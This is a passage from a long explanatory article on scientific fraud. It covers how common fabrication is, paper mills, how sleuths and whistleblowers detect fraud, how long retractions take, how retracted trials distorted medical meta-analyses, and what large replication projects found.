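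These are rates of distrust, not fabrication. An honest team that registered its trial late would lose marks, while a careful fabricator could register on time and invent a believable number of dropouts. Assessors also differ. People who applied a draft of Mol and colleagues' checklist to the same articles agreed on 65 per cent of the yes-or-no answers.

### Papers made to order

The surveys and Carlisle's study mostly concern researchers who falsify their own work. A paper mill is a business that produces fake or low-quality papers and sells either the papers or places in their author lists. According to *How to fight fake papers*, the price depends on the buyer's position in the list and the journal's standing. *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills* reports that one mill accounted for 450 publications with more than 800 authors from 300 universities. Surveys may miss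 this trade almost completely, because a doctor who buys a place on a finished paper can truthfully deny having made up any data.

Nobody has a firm figure for how many manuscripts paper mills produce. *A call for research* cites an estimate that they produced between 2 and 46 per cent of the manuscripts journals received from 2019 to 2021. Ioannidis (2024) reports in *Transparency, bias, and reproducibility across science* that the publisher Wiley tried a new detection tool on about 10,000 submissions a month to 270 journals, and the tool flagged 10 to 13 per cent as mill products. Both figures are for submissions, many of which journals reject, and a flagged submission did not necessarily come from a mill.

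In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted paper-mill articles, then used it to search for similar text in cancer research from 1999 to 2024. This method can cover a whole field with little effort, but it measures only resemblance to retracted mill papers. Honest papers written to a formula may also resemble them, and the model had no examples from mills whose papers nobody had retracted.

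Paper mills can increase their output much faster than a lone fabricator can. In 2025, Reese Richardson and colleagues described this organised fraud and showed that implausible ties between authors and editors can help expose it. In a commentary on their work, *Confronting the inevitable*, Singer (2025) argues that the cost of producing another fake paper is falling towards zero while peer review stays expensive. AI is one reason the cost is falling. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, a journal editor's account from 2026, describes mills that now use AI to write their articles and openly shared datasets to fabricate new datasets. Data that honest researchers release for others to check therefore also help forgers produce realistic numbers.

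### What share is caught

Here, a fabricated paper counts as caught when a journal formally retracts it, which requires someone to notice the problem and the journal to act. Several groups have recorded what happened after critics identified suspect papers. Bik reported all 782 papers she had identified to the journals, and told Science Chronicle (2019) what had happened to them after about five years. *Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis* gives the figures for a list of suspected paper-mill articles that she and others compiled.

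| Suspect papers | Number | Retracted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected mill papers, by March 2021 | over 1,300 | 370 | about 28% | *Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis* |
| Women's health papers, by April 2024 | 891 | 152 | 17% | Shivantha and colleagues |
| Animal studies of brain haemorrhage, by July 2025 | 243 | 19 | 8% | Aquarius and colleagues |
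| Papers with duplicated images, by 2019 | 782 | 44 | 6% | Science Chronicle |

Not all of these papers deserved retraction. Journals corrected 196 of Bik's 782, and many of those were presumably honest mistakes. But even if all 44 retractions were among the 196 papers with altered pictures, journals had retracted only 22 per cent of that group. Inaction explains much of the rest. Journals had reached no decision on 628 of the 891 women's health papers, although when they did decide, 86 per cent of the time they retracted the paper or published a warning. Bik wrote in Science Integrity Digest's *Is science self-correcting?* (2026) that the journal *Cytokine* had still not acted on 26 of the 30 papers she reported to it in 2015.

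Journals should retract a smaller share of all fabricated papers than of those in the table, because somebody had already noticed the ones in the table. Totals give a rough figure. In May 2016, Bik and colleagues found 4,160 retracted publications among more than 24 million in PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, or 0.017 per cent. Suppose that every one of these retractions was for fabrication or falsification, which is generous to the journals, and that no more would follow for papers already published. Suppose also that between 0.2 and 2 per cent of the papers were fabricated or falsified. The lower figure matches the imagined researchers who each cheat once. The upper figure lies between the two counts of suspicious images and assumes that the rest of biomedicine is about as bad as papers with Western blots. Journals would then have caught between 0.9 and 8.5 per cent of the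 fabricated or falsified papers.

Retractions have become more common. Shivantha and colleagues cite a fourfold rise in the rate for European biomedical papers between 2000 and 2021. If the overall share had also quadrupled since 2016 and fabrication had not increased, the range would be about 3 to 34 per cent. The growth of paper mills makes it doubtful that fabrication has not increased, and the top of the range is above the retraction rate for any group in the table. Journals probably retract between 1 and 30 per cent of fabricated papers eventually, with the true figure more likely in the lower half of that range.

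Science can be catching most of its frauds only if fabrication is far rarer than assumed here. The retractions of 2016 would cover most fabricated papers only if no more than about 0.02 per cent of papers were fabricated. At that rate, about four of Bik's 20,621 papers would be fabricated, so nearly all of the 196 with altered pictures would need innocent explanations. Fabrication may be more common in papers with blots than in the average paper, but hardly by enough to explain the difference.

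If at least 98 per cent of papers are free of fabrication, the cause must therefore act before publication, not through retraction afterwards. It could be researchers' honesty, their fear of exposure or rejection by journals. Rejection alone is a weak barrier, because an author can submit the same paper elsewhere and confidentiality stops editors from warning one another. At least 15 of the 43 trials that Carlisle judged fatally flawed had been published by the time he wrote, all but a few of them in other journals.

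## Who discovers fraud, and how?

A journal retracts a fabricated paper only after someone suspects fabrication. That person may be an insider, such as a student or co-author who worked on the study. Insiders know things that no reader can know, but their jobs often depend on the person they would have to accuse. Outsiders can speak more freely, but they have only the published paper and perhaps a data file to examine.

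### Colleagues or strangers?

*Scientific Misconduct and the Myth of Self-Correction in Science* (Stroebe, Postmes and Spears, 2012) examined how known frauds in psychology and other disciplines were discovered. Whistleblowers with inside information exposed most of them. Peer review and failed replications, which people usually mean when they say that science corrects itself, therefore exposed a minority at most.

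The three psychologists used a convenience sample, meaning cases that were easy to find, so famous frauds are probably overrepresented. Any such survey also includes only exposed frauds, so if insiders stay silent about most of what they see, it misses those cases.

In *Fraud and Misconduct in Research*, Ben-Yehuda and Oliver-Lumerman studied nearly 750 cases from 1880 to 2010 and also found that colleagues or collaborators had often reported the perpetrator. A later review, *Addressing researcher fraud*, still calls people close to the research the most common source of allegations, but it relies on earlier reviews, including that of Stroebe and colleagues, rather than a newer count. The surveys are hard to update because universities often keep their misconduct reports private. Oransky and Marcus (2025) call the result a critical evidence gap in *Why Universities Should Make Misconduct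 Reports Public*.

Figures from PubPeer, a website where anyone can comment on published papers, give a rough idea of what outsiders have done since. According to Retraction Watch, journals have issued 59,843 retractions since PubPeer opened in October 2012, and in 20,784 of these cases, or about 35 per cent, the paper already had comments there. That share may overstate the role of outsiders, because some commenters may have been insiders writing anonymously and some comments may have had nothing to do with the retraction. It also leaves out outsiders who wrote only to journals.

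Paper mills have done more to change who discovers fraud. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) counts 246 papers that journals retracted for paper-mill reasons in 2020 and 6,782 in 2023, about half of all retractions that year. Everyone involved in a mill is buying or selling, so there is no wronged student to complain. Outsiders and publishers' staff therefore probably found the problems in most of the papers retracted in recent years, while insiders may still expose most of the individual researchers who invent data.

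### Three junior researchers and a dean

Diederik Stapel was a prominent social psychologist and a dean at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. He would plan an experiment with a student or colleague, say he would have it run at schools where he had contacts, and return with a data set he had made up. His collaborators could mistake this for generosity, and it kept them away from the participants and questionnaires.

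Three junior researchers at Tilburg became suspicious of Diederik Stapel's data and took their evidence to their department head in the summer of 2011. He confessed within weeks. Committees at the three universities where he had worked later found fraud in more than 50 of his papers. A reviewer would have seen only tidy results that agreed with the theory, but someone in the department could ask to see the questionnaires and notice that nobody ever produced them.

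Working closely with a fabricator is not always enough to discover the fraud, however. De Peuter and Storms (2021), in *Whistleblowing in Science*, describe a young psychologist who began as a research assistant to Karen Ruggiero at Harvard and lost all three of his publications when her fraud came out. He later went to work under Stapel. By 2011 he had published 16 papers, 13 with Stapel, and seven of the 16 had to be withdrawn. Investigators cleared him of all blame. Despite his experience with Ruggiero, he did not recognise Stapel's fraud, because he too received the data ready-made.

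### Averages that cannot exist

Outsiders usually have to work with averages. Retraction Watch's *Meet the scientific sleuths* (2018) credits James Heathers and Nick Brown with creating tools that others can use to find problems. They devised a test called GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which applies when every participant gives a whole-number answer, such as a rating from one to seven.

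Suppose a paper reports that 28 people gave whole-number ratings with an average of 5.19. The sum of the ratings must be a whole number, but 5.19 times 28 is 145.32. The nearest possible sums, 145 and 146, give averages that round to 5.18 and 5.21. No set of 28 whole-number ratings can average 5.19, so something in the report is wrong.

When 28 people give whole-number scores, their average can end in only 28 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals, so an invented average would fail the test about 72 per cent of the time. With 90 people the figure falls to 10 per cent, and with 100 or more the test is useless because every average to two decimals is possible.

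A failure can also have an innocent cause. If one of the 28 people skipped the question, the average could be 140/27, which rounds to 5.19. If each person's score was the average of three questions, the divisor is 84, and 436/84 also rounds to 5.19. Or the author may have mistyped 5.18. And a fabricator who makes up all 28 ratings and averages them in a spreadsheet will always pass.

Michèle Nuijten's statcheck, which she calls a "spellcheck for statistics", recalculates the significance of a result from the other numbers printed beside it. It mostly finds typing errors, as Scientific American's *How a Data Detective Exposed Suspicious Medical Trials* reports, and Nuijten does not want people to associate it with fraud.

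### Groups that are too alike

John Carlisle, who later inspected the spreadsheets of trials submitted to *Anaesthesia*, first became known for a test that can be done with only the published paper. Random allocation should make the two groups in a trial similar in age, weight and height at the start, but not too similar. The first table of a trial report usually gives the average and spread of each characteristic in each group.

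For each characteristic, Carlisle calculates a P value, the probability that random allocation would produce a difference at least as large as the one reported. A value near 1 means the groups are almost identical, and a value near 0 means they are very different. In properly randomised trials, these values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Carlisle combines them into one figure for the whole trial. If that figure is too high, the groups are suspiciously well matched, and if it is too low, the team may have allocated patients wrongly.

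A P value should exceed 0.8 by chance one time in five. The P values for five unrelated characteristics should therefore all exceed 0.8 in about one trial in 3,000 (0.2⁵). This result proves little about a single paper, because among 5,000 honest trials one or two would produce it. But chance becomes a very implausible explanation when one author's trials produce it repeatedly.

The Japanese anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii published a long series of trials of drugs for nausea and vomiting after surgery. In 2000, Peter Kranke and two colleagues in Germany wrote to the journal *Anesthesia & Analgesia* that his data were "incredibly nice", because side effects were improbably similar from group to group. Fujii replied, and journals went on publishing his trials for another decade. In 2012, Carlisle published an analysis of 168 of them and found that in many cases the probability of such patterns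 arising by chance was "infinitesimally small". Journal editors then asked Fujii's current and former universities to investigate, and he lost his post at Toho University that year. Scientific American reported in 2019 that 183 of his papers had been retracted, which was then a record.

Stapel was exposed within weeks of his juniors' report, whereas Fujii was not exposed until twelve years after outside researchers first questioned his data in print. But the statistical case against Fujii did not depend on help from anyone who worked with him, which mattered because one of his frequent co-authors, Yuhji Saitoh, turned out to have extremely suspicious data of his own. The case did require a great many papers. If Fujii had invented only one trial, it could have passed for an honest trial whose data looked unusual by chance.

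The test also raises false alarms. It assumes that the characteristics are unrelated, but tall people tend to be heavy, so groups that match in height will probably match in weight. When Carlisle applied the test to more than 5,000 trials in eight journals, he found suspect data in 90. By 2019, journals had retracted at least ten of these papers and corrected six. One reported a well-known trial of the Mediterranean diet, in which the researchers had made a mistake in assigning participants to groups. They removed the affected data and republished the paper with similar conclusions, and nobody suggested fraud. The editor of *Anesthesiology*, which had published 12 of the 90, called Carlisle's article "ethically questionable" and a disservice to the authors.

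A team that randomises real patients properly and then falsifies only the results will pass. In the invented heart trial, secretly removing three patients would hardly change the average age or weight of either group. A fabricator can also pass by having a computer draw both groups at random from the same population.

Fabricators may still get published after a checker catches them. *Scientific American* describes a South Korean trial that *Anesthesia & Analgesia* rejected after Carlisle found that the patient data did not match the summary. The authors then sent the paper to Carlisle's own journal with different patient data. He recognised it, and the journal rejected it too. A few months later it appeared in a third journal, which retracted it in 2017 after Carlisle told the editor its history.

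### Copied pictures and strange phrases

Searching for duplicated images takes less mathematics. Grove (2026), in *Scientific sleuthing*, profiles Mu Yang, a neuroscientist at Columbia University who spends up to 30 hours a week on it. Often she only has to enlarge a picture. Photographs of real samples contain accidental details, such as specks and ragged edges, which two separate experiments will not share. If the same details appear in two pictures, perhaps rotated or flipped, one is a copy of the other. Yang studies mouse behaviour, but she can spot copies in chemistry papers she knows little about. She once found the same graph, in different forms, in 72 papers. Her reports have led to more than 300 retractions since 2022.

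Like the screen that Bik's team ran, such a search misses invented numbers and any falsely labelled photograph that appears only once.

Paper mills leave traces in their wording too. The French computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac pioneered the search for "tortured phrases", such as "fluffy rationale" for "fuzzy logic", which appear when someone swaps in synonyms to get past plagiarism software. In 2026, Retraction Watch reports, IOP Publishing retracted nearly 100 conference papers that contained them. Cabanac has also commented on more than 1,700 articles that cite retracted work. Such citations are a weaker signal, since *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* points out that the article may just be in a journal that is removing bad papers. Mills that write with language models don't need to swap in synonyms, so searching for tortured phrases will probably catch fewer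 of them in future.

### When the records are gone

All these methods raise suspicions, but settling them usually requires records that only the authors or their institution hold. In 2011, the American psychologist Uri Simonsohn thought that a paper by Dirk Smeesters of Erasmus University in Rotterdam looked too good to be true, and asked him for the data. The file Smeesters sent made Simonsohn more suspicious. Yong, in *Why a new case of misconduct in psychology heralds interesting times*, contrasts this detection by an outsider with psychology's three big earlier cases (Ruggiero, Marc Hauser and Stapel), all of which insiders had exposed. But settling the case still took a university committee, which asked Smeesters for the raw data behind two papers. He could not produce them, and he admitted selecting data to reach a significant result.

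Missing records do not always mean guilt. Mario Schietroma, an Italian surgeon whose trials Carlisle and a colleague called unreliable, says he lost his raw data in the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. An outsider cannot tell whether such an explanation is true, and a fabricator can give it as easily as an unlucky researcher.

Investigating suspected fraud can depend heavily on what a laboratory has kept, as a case at the Francis Crick Institute in London shows. In October 2026, *Science Translational Medicine* retracted a 2022 paper that had tested in mice whether a COVID-19 vaccine aimed at one part of the virus could protect against a wider range of variants. Retraction Watch reported that the retraction notice attributed fabricated data in one figure and falsified images in another to the lead author, a former doctoral student at the institute, and that he admitted the fabrication. According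 to the notice, this cast doubt on other experiments in the paper, but the primary data and samples were unavailable, "precluding post hoc verification". What is known about the fabrication also comes partly from his own admission.

*Nature* retracted a 2023 paper on lung cancer because a Ph.D. student had manipulated data supporting its main conclusion. It was the first of his two retractions in one calendar year. Retraction Watch's *Nature retracts paper for data manipulation by Ph.D. student* reports that the concerns reached the institute's integrity team only after publication, and that the institute would not reveal where they came from. The investigation found no evidence of malpractice by the other 48 authors. If they were all honest, they put their names to the paper without noticing the manipulation.

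### What it costs to speak up

Insiders can expose a fraud only if they are willing to report it, and many are unsure whether they would. Roy and Edwards (2023), in *NSF Fellows' perceptions about incentives, research misconduct, and scientific integrity*, surveyed 244 current and former holders of a prestigious American fellowship for graduate students in engineering and computer science. Only 30.7 per cent said they would report a researcher they suspected of misconduct, while 8.6 per cent said they would not and 60.7 per cent did not know. Yet 89 per cent said they felt strongly about doing the right thing even if it might harm their careers.

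Researchers who have witnessed misconduct are a better guide to how often it gets reported than researchers asked to imagine it. Horbach, Breit and colleagues (2020), in *On the Willingness to Report and the Consequences of Reporting Research Misconduct*, analysed the accounts of 194 researchers at eight European universities. Those with permanent jobs had reported 59 per cent of the cases they witnessed, and those on temporary contracts 31 per cent. Witnesses reported 11 of 13 cases of fabrication, but only 6 of 14 cases of falsification and 9 of 28 cases in which someone had picked out favourable results. These numbers are small, and the universities employed over 20,000 academics, so the people who chose to answer are unlikely to be typical. The lower rate among temporary staff is still worrying, because students and junior staff often collect the data and so are best placed to see whether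 someone has altered it.

Many of the junior researchers who kept quiet feared for their careers. Studies disagree on how often such fears come true. De Peuter and Storms cite older studies in which only between a third and 40 per cent of scientific whistleblowers reported no negative effects, and between 15 and 43 per cent came under pressure to drop their allegations. Horbach and colleagues, by contrast, found that 7 per cent of respondents with permanent jobs described a bad consequence, and none of those on temporary contracts did.

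The two findings may not conflict. The older studies concern recognised whistleblowers, while Horbach and colleagues also counted people who had quietly informed someone responsible for such cases. And if the researchers with the most to lose stayed silent, those who spoke up would have suffered less. Even in the Horbach survey, 3 of the 13 accounts of fabrication mentioned bad consequences. The older evidence is also mixed, since one of the studies that De Peuter and Storms cite concluded that lasting harm was rare, and most whistleblowers said they would do the same again.

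Reporting fraud can harm a junior researcher even if no one retaliates. De Peuter and Storms describe a laboratory at the University of Wisconsin that closed because its head had falsified data. Most of the graduate students would have had to start almost from scratch elsewhere, and three, who had put in 16 years between them, gave up their research.

A whistleblower also needs someone to act. More than half of the temporary staff in the European survey said nothing had changed, and one doctoral student recalled a professor who insisted on keeping a case from the ethics officer. Universities have their own reputations to protect. Oransky and Marcus recount how Ohio State University looked into anonymous allegations against one of its researchers and in 2011 attributed the errors in his images to "disorganization". The following year, the US Office of Research Integrity announced that he had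 falsified or fabricated several of the images.

### Checkers without pay

The outsiders who search the literature for errors and fraud are often called sleuths, and they mostly do it in their spare time. Carlisle works at his laptop before breakfast, when he can't get back to sleep. "It is not a very rewarding type of work to do," Nuijten told Scientific American, because finding flaws in other people's papers doesn't make anyone popular.

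Questioning a paper can also be risky. Carlo Croce, a well-known cancer researcher, sued David Sanders of Purdue University for libel after Sanders questioned images in Croce's papers, but Croce lost. In 2026 a Swiss court cleared another sleuth of defamation and awarded him his legal costs, according to Retraction Watch. Even winning such a case takes time and nerve, and most readers of a suspicious paper would rather avoid it.

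Large rewards exist but are rare. The US False Claims Act lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over misused public money and keep a share of the money recovered. Grove reports that Sholto David, a British laboratory scientist, will receive $2.63 million of the $15 million that the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute agreed to pay after he found duplicated images in its researchers' papers. The institute did not admit fraud. By then David had written more than 6,000 comments on PubPeer, and he says he did not start for the money.

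David admits to some irritation that people who publish manipulated images hold senior research jobs while he does routine laboratory work. He replies to critics that his motives shouldn't matter, because a scientific claim is either true or not. He is right about the kind of evidence he finds, because anyone can put two pictures side by side and see that they match. Merton had this kind of policing in mind, and it doesn't require the people doing it to be virtuous. But when a student says that she never saw any patients, her colleagues must either take her word or find records that confirm it.

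Frauds that leave no trace in print therefore come to light mainly when someone close to the work takes a risk to report them. Outsiders find the others by choosing to check published papers, usually without pay. There are few of these outsiders relative to the number of papers, and Yang concedes that they cannot keep up with the paper mills.

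## How long do false results stand, and what harm do they do meanwhile?

A false result can mislead people from the day a journal publishes it until its last user learns that it is wrong. Researchers usually measure only part of that period, the retraction lag between a paper's publication and its formal withdrawal. The lag consists of the time before anyone publicly doubts the paper and the time the journal then takes to act, and either can be long. Twelve years passed between the first published doubts about Fujii's trials and his exposure.

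### From publication to retraction

Joëts and Mignon (2025), in *Slaying the Undead*, measured the time from publication to retraction for 25,480 retracted research articles from all disciplines. The average was 1,045 days, nearly three years, but a minority of very long delays pulls it up, and the median was 640 days. Journals retracted a quarter of the articles within 285 days and another quarter after more than 1,387 days. One article stood for 81 years. Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, found a median of about two years for papers from the last decade.

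Problems with data take longer than most to resolve. After allowing for differences such as region and year of publication, Joëts and Mignon found that papers with data problems took about 51 per cent longer to retract than papers withdrawn for no specified reason. Plagiarised papers took 12.5 per cent longer. An editor can confirm plagiarism by comparing two texts, but needs the original records to confirm that someone invented the data.

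Even a prominent paper can stand for years before it is retracted. *Journal's investigation into paper finds modern text in images* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the *American Economic Review* retracted a 2019 paper about a work programme in Italy after the Second World War. The journal had found modern lettering in images supposedly from the mid-twentieth century.

### From the first doubt to retraction

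The dates of PubPeer comments make it possible to estimate the second part of the delay. According to Retraction Watch's *Do PubPeer comments make a difference?* (2026), the median time from first comment to retraction was 10 months for the 20,784 papers that had PubPeer comments before journals retracted them. Journals issued an expression of concern, a formal warning short of retraction, for more than 2,500 papers. The median time from first comment to that warning was 11 months.

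If the whole lag is about two years, a typical retracted paper goes unquestioned for about a year and then waits most of another year for the journal to act. This split is rough because the two medians come from different sets of papers, and because the first PubPeer comment may come long after someone has written privately to the journal. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 22.1 months from the submission of a concern to the journal's first correction.

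Widely read papers are more likely to attract comments. In a blog post, *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles*, deevybee (2026) looked at 800 papers with at least 100 citations that publishers had retracted or withdrawn between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 58 per cent already had comments on PubPeer, compared with about 35 per cent of all papers retracted since the site opened. The post attributes the delay between comments and retraction to publishers' fear of lawsuits and reputational damage, and to the work that a fair investigation takes.

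Some of these waits have not ended. In December 2025, an Australian researcher told two Elsevier journals that a new paper on soil conservation in China closely resembled her own on forests in Bangladesh. Nearly a year later, Retraction Watch reported that the publisher was still investigating. The case will not count towards any average time to retraction until the journal retracts the paper.

### Why the true delays are longer

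These lags cover only retracted papers, so a false paper that nobody catches cannot raise the average, however long it stands. Recent papers cannot have long lags yet, because a paper published in 2023 and retracted by the end of 2026 has a lag of less than four years.

Suppose journals publish 100 false papers every year. They retract 10 of each year's papers after one year, 10 after five years and 10 after fifteen years, and never retract the other 70. Someone who calculated the average lag at the end of 2026 would find the following.

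| Year of publication | Retracted by the end of 2026 | Average lag of the retracted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 30 of 100 | 7 years |
| 2018 | 20 of 100 | 3 years |
| 2023 | 10 of 100 | 1 year |

The average appears to fall from seven years to one, although journals have not become faster at retracting papers. The average also leaves out the 70 papers that will never be retracted, and in this example the typical false paper is one of them. The same is probably true of fabricated papers in reality, since journals seem to retract fewer than a third of them.

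Real data show a similar fall. Venturini and colleagues found a median lag of about 21 years for papers published in 1992 and two years for recent papers. Joëts and Mignon calculated that the lag shrinks by 7 per cent with each later year of publication, and they attribute this to closer scrutiny. Some of the improvement is probably real, because before 2012 PubPeer did not exist and few people searched systematically for copied images. But Joëts and Mignon's sample contains only retracted papers, which leaves out recent papers that will be retracted later, so the lag would seem to shrink even if scrutiny had stayed the same. Venturini and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding papers published after 2021, though they accept that journals may not have finished retracting papers from 2018 onwards.

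Palmer, in *Retractions Occurring More Quickly*, describes a 2013 study in which the average lag to retraction was about 50 months before 2002 and 24 months afterwards. Even then, the researchers cautioned that people might not yet have recognised the recent articles that needed retracting.

### Batches and honest mistakes

The time from publication to retraction varies widely between publishers. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, analysed 46,087 retractions and found medians ranging from 41 days at IEEE, an engineering society that publishes many conference papers, to 1,568 days at PLoS. Elsevier's median was 558 days and Wiley's 940. A long median does not necessarily mean that a publisher is slow, because a publisher that retracts ten-year-old papers will have a longer median than one that ignores them.

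Mass retractions distort the averages further. When a publisher retracts hundreds of papers together, each paper's lag is its age on that date. Hindawi, which retracted thousands of suspected paper-mill articles around the time Wiley bought it, and IEEE together account for 47 per cent of the retractions in Oppenlaender's data. The average lag across all ten publishers is about 759 days, but without those two it is about 1,148 days.

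Batch retractions can also lengthen the average time to retraction if the papers are old. The journal *Bioengineered* retracted 119 papers in October 2026 amid an investigation into suspected paper-mill activity, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026). Its publisher had stopped taking new submissions in July 2025, so most of the papers had probably been in print for over a year.

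A retracted paper may be neither fraudulent nor false. *Annals of Internal Medicine* retracted a trial of treatments for Long COVID because the authors had not reported the doses of one drug, and published a corrected version the same day. A plagiarised paper may repeat a true finding. Almost all the retractions by ACM, a computing society, came after it was discovered that someone had compromised the peer review of conference papers, which does not show whether the results were right. Ioannidis and colleagues (2025), in *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions*, therefore advise judging retractions case by case. Retraction lags measure how long journals take to withdraw papers for any reason. The lag for fabrication alone is probably longer, because data problems take so much time.

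### What retracted trials did to medical evidence

The harm false results do while they stand is easiest to trace in medicine, because doctors combine trials in a documented way. A systematic review gathers the trials on a question, and a meta-analysis pools their results into a single estimate. Guideline panels use these estimates to recommend treatments.

Xu and colleagues searched the papers that cited 1,330 randomised trials retracted by November 2024. They found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled data from at least one of these trials. Only 312 of the trials, or 23.5 per cent, had entered a meta-analysis, but each of those had affected about 13 meta-analyses on average. The team reproduced 3,902 meta-analyses exactly, then repeated each calculation without the retracted trials.

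Statistical significance changed in 16.0 per cent of the meta-analyses. The direction of the effect changed in 8.4 per cent, so a treatment that had looked better than the alternative now looked worse, or the reverse. Both changed in 3.9 per cent. The size of the effect changed by more than half in 15.7 per cent. Many of the meta-analyses shared a trial or came from the same review, and these percentages allow for that.

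The same figures can also be read more reassuringly. Significance or direction changed in 20.6 per cent of the meta-analyses, so about four in five kept both. The typical meta-analysis contained one retracted trial, about a sixth of its total, and the other trials were usually enough to preserve the result. Pooling results from several teams therefore gives some protection against a dishonest team, even when nobody has detected the dishonesty.

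This protection is weakest where there is little evidence. Meta-analyses with fewer trials changed more often, and in 5 per cent of the meta-analyses the team found, every trial had been retracted. Results about side effects changed direction more often than results about benefits (11.6 against 8.0 per cent), perhaps because side effects are rarer and fewer trials report them.

Neither reading shows exactly how much damage false data did. Removing any trial makes a pooled result less certain, so some results would have lost significance even if the removed trials had been sound. Significance changed about as often when the retraction had nothing to do with data (16.0 per cent) as when it did (15.7 per cent). But the remaining trials may include undetected fabrications, so a result that survived the removal is not necessarily true.

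Xu and colleagues traced the effect on guidelines through the 218 meta-analyses whose conclusions had changed most. In these, the effect had reversed direction, and the result had either gained or lost significance or been significant both times. The meta-analyses came from 68 reviews, which 157 guideline documents had used. The true number of guideline documents affected is probably higher, because the team searched only for documents in English and did not count guidelines that cited a retracted trial directly.

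A guideline can, however, use a distorted review without giving bad advice. John Carlisle, who later exposed Fujii, and a colleague wrote one of the 68, a 2006 review of drugs to prevent nausea after surgery. It pooled 19 trials comparing how well two of the drugs, droperidol and granisetron, prevented nausea. After the team removed the retracted trials, only three remained, and granisetron's apparent advantage disappeared. A 2014 American guideline cited the review but did not rely on that apparent advantage.

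The same guideline stated that the safety of such drugs was "well established", citing the huge amount of data and valid meta-analyses. All eight trials that the review used to judge whether droperidol causes dizziness have since been retracted. The retractions remove the review's evidence that droperidol does not cause dizziness, but they don't show that it does. Xu and colleagues counted documents, not patients, so their figures don't show how many people received worse treatment.

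Faster retraction would have prevented only some of this. The 1,330 trials took a median of 21.3 months to be retracted, and a quarter took more than seven years. About 62 per cent of the affected reviews came out before any of their trials had been retracted, so their authors had no retraction notice to find. The other 38 per cent came out after at least one retraction. Some of these authors may have finished their analysis before the notice appeared, but others could have found it by looking.

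### Cited after retraction

Other researchers also keep citing retracted papers. Thornhill (2026), in *Retracted, but still cited*, matched a database of retractions against an open index of citations and found 323,756 citations made after the cited paper was retracted. That was about a third of all citations to retracted papers with a known citation date. The share ranges from 18.7 to 45.0 per cent depending on which citations count as coming after the retraction, for instance whether those from the same year are included.

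Manuscripts finished before a retraction but published after it can't explain most of these citations, because the median gap between the retraction and the later citation was 614 days. Most retracted papers receive few such citations, and the median is three. In a random sample of 397 retracted papers, *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) found that 53 per cent had at least one citation from a year or more after retraction.

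Citing a retracted paper is harmless if the citing author mentions the retraction. Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism has been cited 1,519 times since its retraction, in many cases presumably as a warning. But most citations of retracted papers seem to give no warning. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* cites a study of biomedical articles in which only 5.4 per cent of the passages citing a retracted paper mentioned its retraction.

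The effect of retraction on citations is less clear. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* also cites evidence that highly cited papers lose more citations than others after retraction. But Retraction Watch describes a 2026 study of 172 papers by one nutrition researcher, in which retractions and other warnings did not noticeably reduce citations. That result may not hold for other authors. Retraction may reduce citations most when a paper is famous enough for people to hear that it was retracted.

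Errors also persist outside journals. Retraction Watch reports that when Wikipedia cited a paper that was later retracted, editors took a median of 3.68 years to correct the citation. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* estimates that one collection of papers used to train language models contains about 12,229 retracted ones. For 79 per cent of these, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction, so a model trained on it alone could not learn that they were retracted.

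Readers can avoid some of this by checking their sources against a list of retractions, which software can do automatically. Cochrane has begun checking its more than 9,500 reviews this way and has found dozens that include retracted studies. But the check can flag a trial only after a journal has retracted it, so it does not protect anyone who relies on the trial before then.

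## What does replication catch?

Other researchers can question a published result by replicating the study with new data. They don't have to wait for the journal to retract the paper, see the first team's records, or accuse anyone.

The broadest recent evidence on how often published claims pass this test comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 865 researchers took part. They drew on papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals across the social and behavioural sciences, from economics to psychology.

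### About half of the claims held up

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the programme's replications of 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. All the claims were positive results, such as a difference between two groups. A separate team designed each replication, used the original materials where it could, and had its plan reviewed before starting. Some teams recruited new participants, and others found existing data that the original authors had not used.

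By the most common standard, a replication succeeds if its result is statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. This happened for 151 of the 274 claims, or 55.1 per cent. Most of the rest showed no significant effect, but 24 showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Some papers supplied several claims, and when each paper counts only once, the success rate is 49.3 per cent.

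Effects were also smaller in the replications. Tyner and colleagues measured them with Pearson's r, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. The median fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with the other, so that share fell from about 6 per cent to 1 per cent.

A study can miss a real effect by chance, especially a small one. Its statistical power is the probability that it will get a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. The median power of the SCORE replications was 99.6 per cent for an effect as large as the original one, so chance would explain few of the failed replications if the original estimates were right. But many true effects may be smaller. A replication with 545 participants, the median in SCORE, would almost always detect a true correlation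 of 0.25, but would detect one of 0.10 only about two-thirds of the time. Some of the claims that failed to replicate are therefore probably true, though with smaller effects than first reported.

The sample was also not fully random. Of 1,500 eligible papers, teams started work on 198 and finished 164, and they tended to avoid studies that would take too much time or money. Nobody knows whether the studies they avoided would have replicated more or less often.

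### Thirteen ways to judge a replication

Tyner and colleagues judged the same replications by 13 criteria and got success rates from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. A hypothetical pair of studies with the median figures from SCORE shows how this can happen. The original has 206 participants and finds a correlation of 0.25, and the replication has 545 and finds 0.10.

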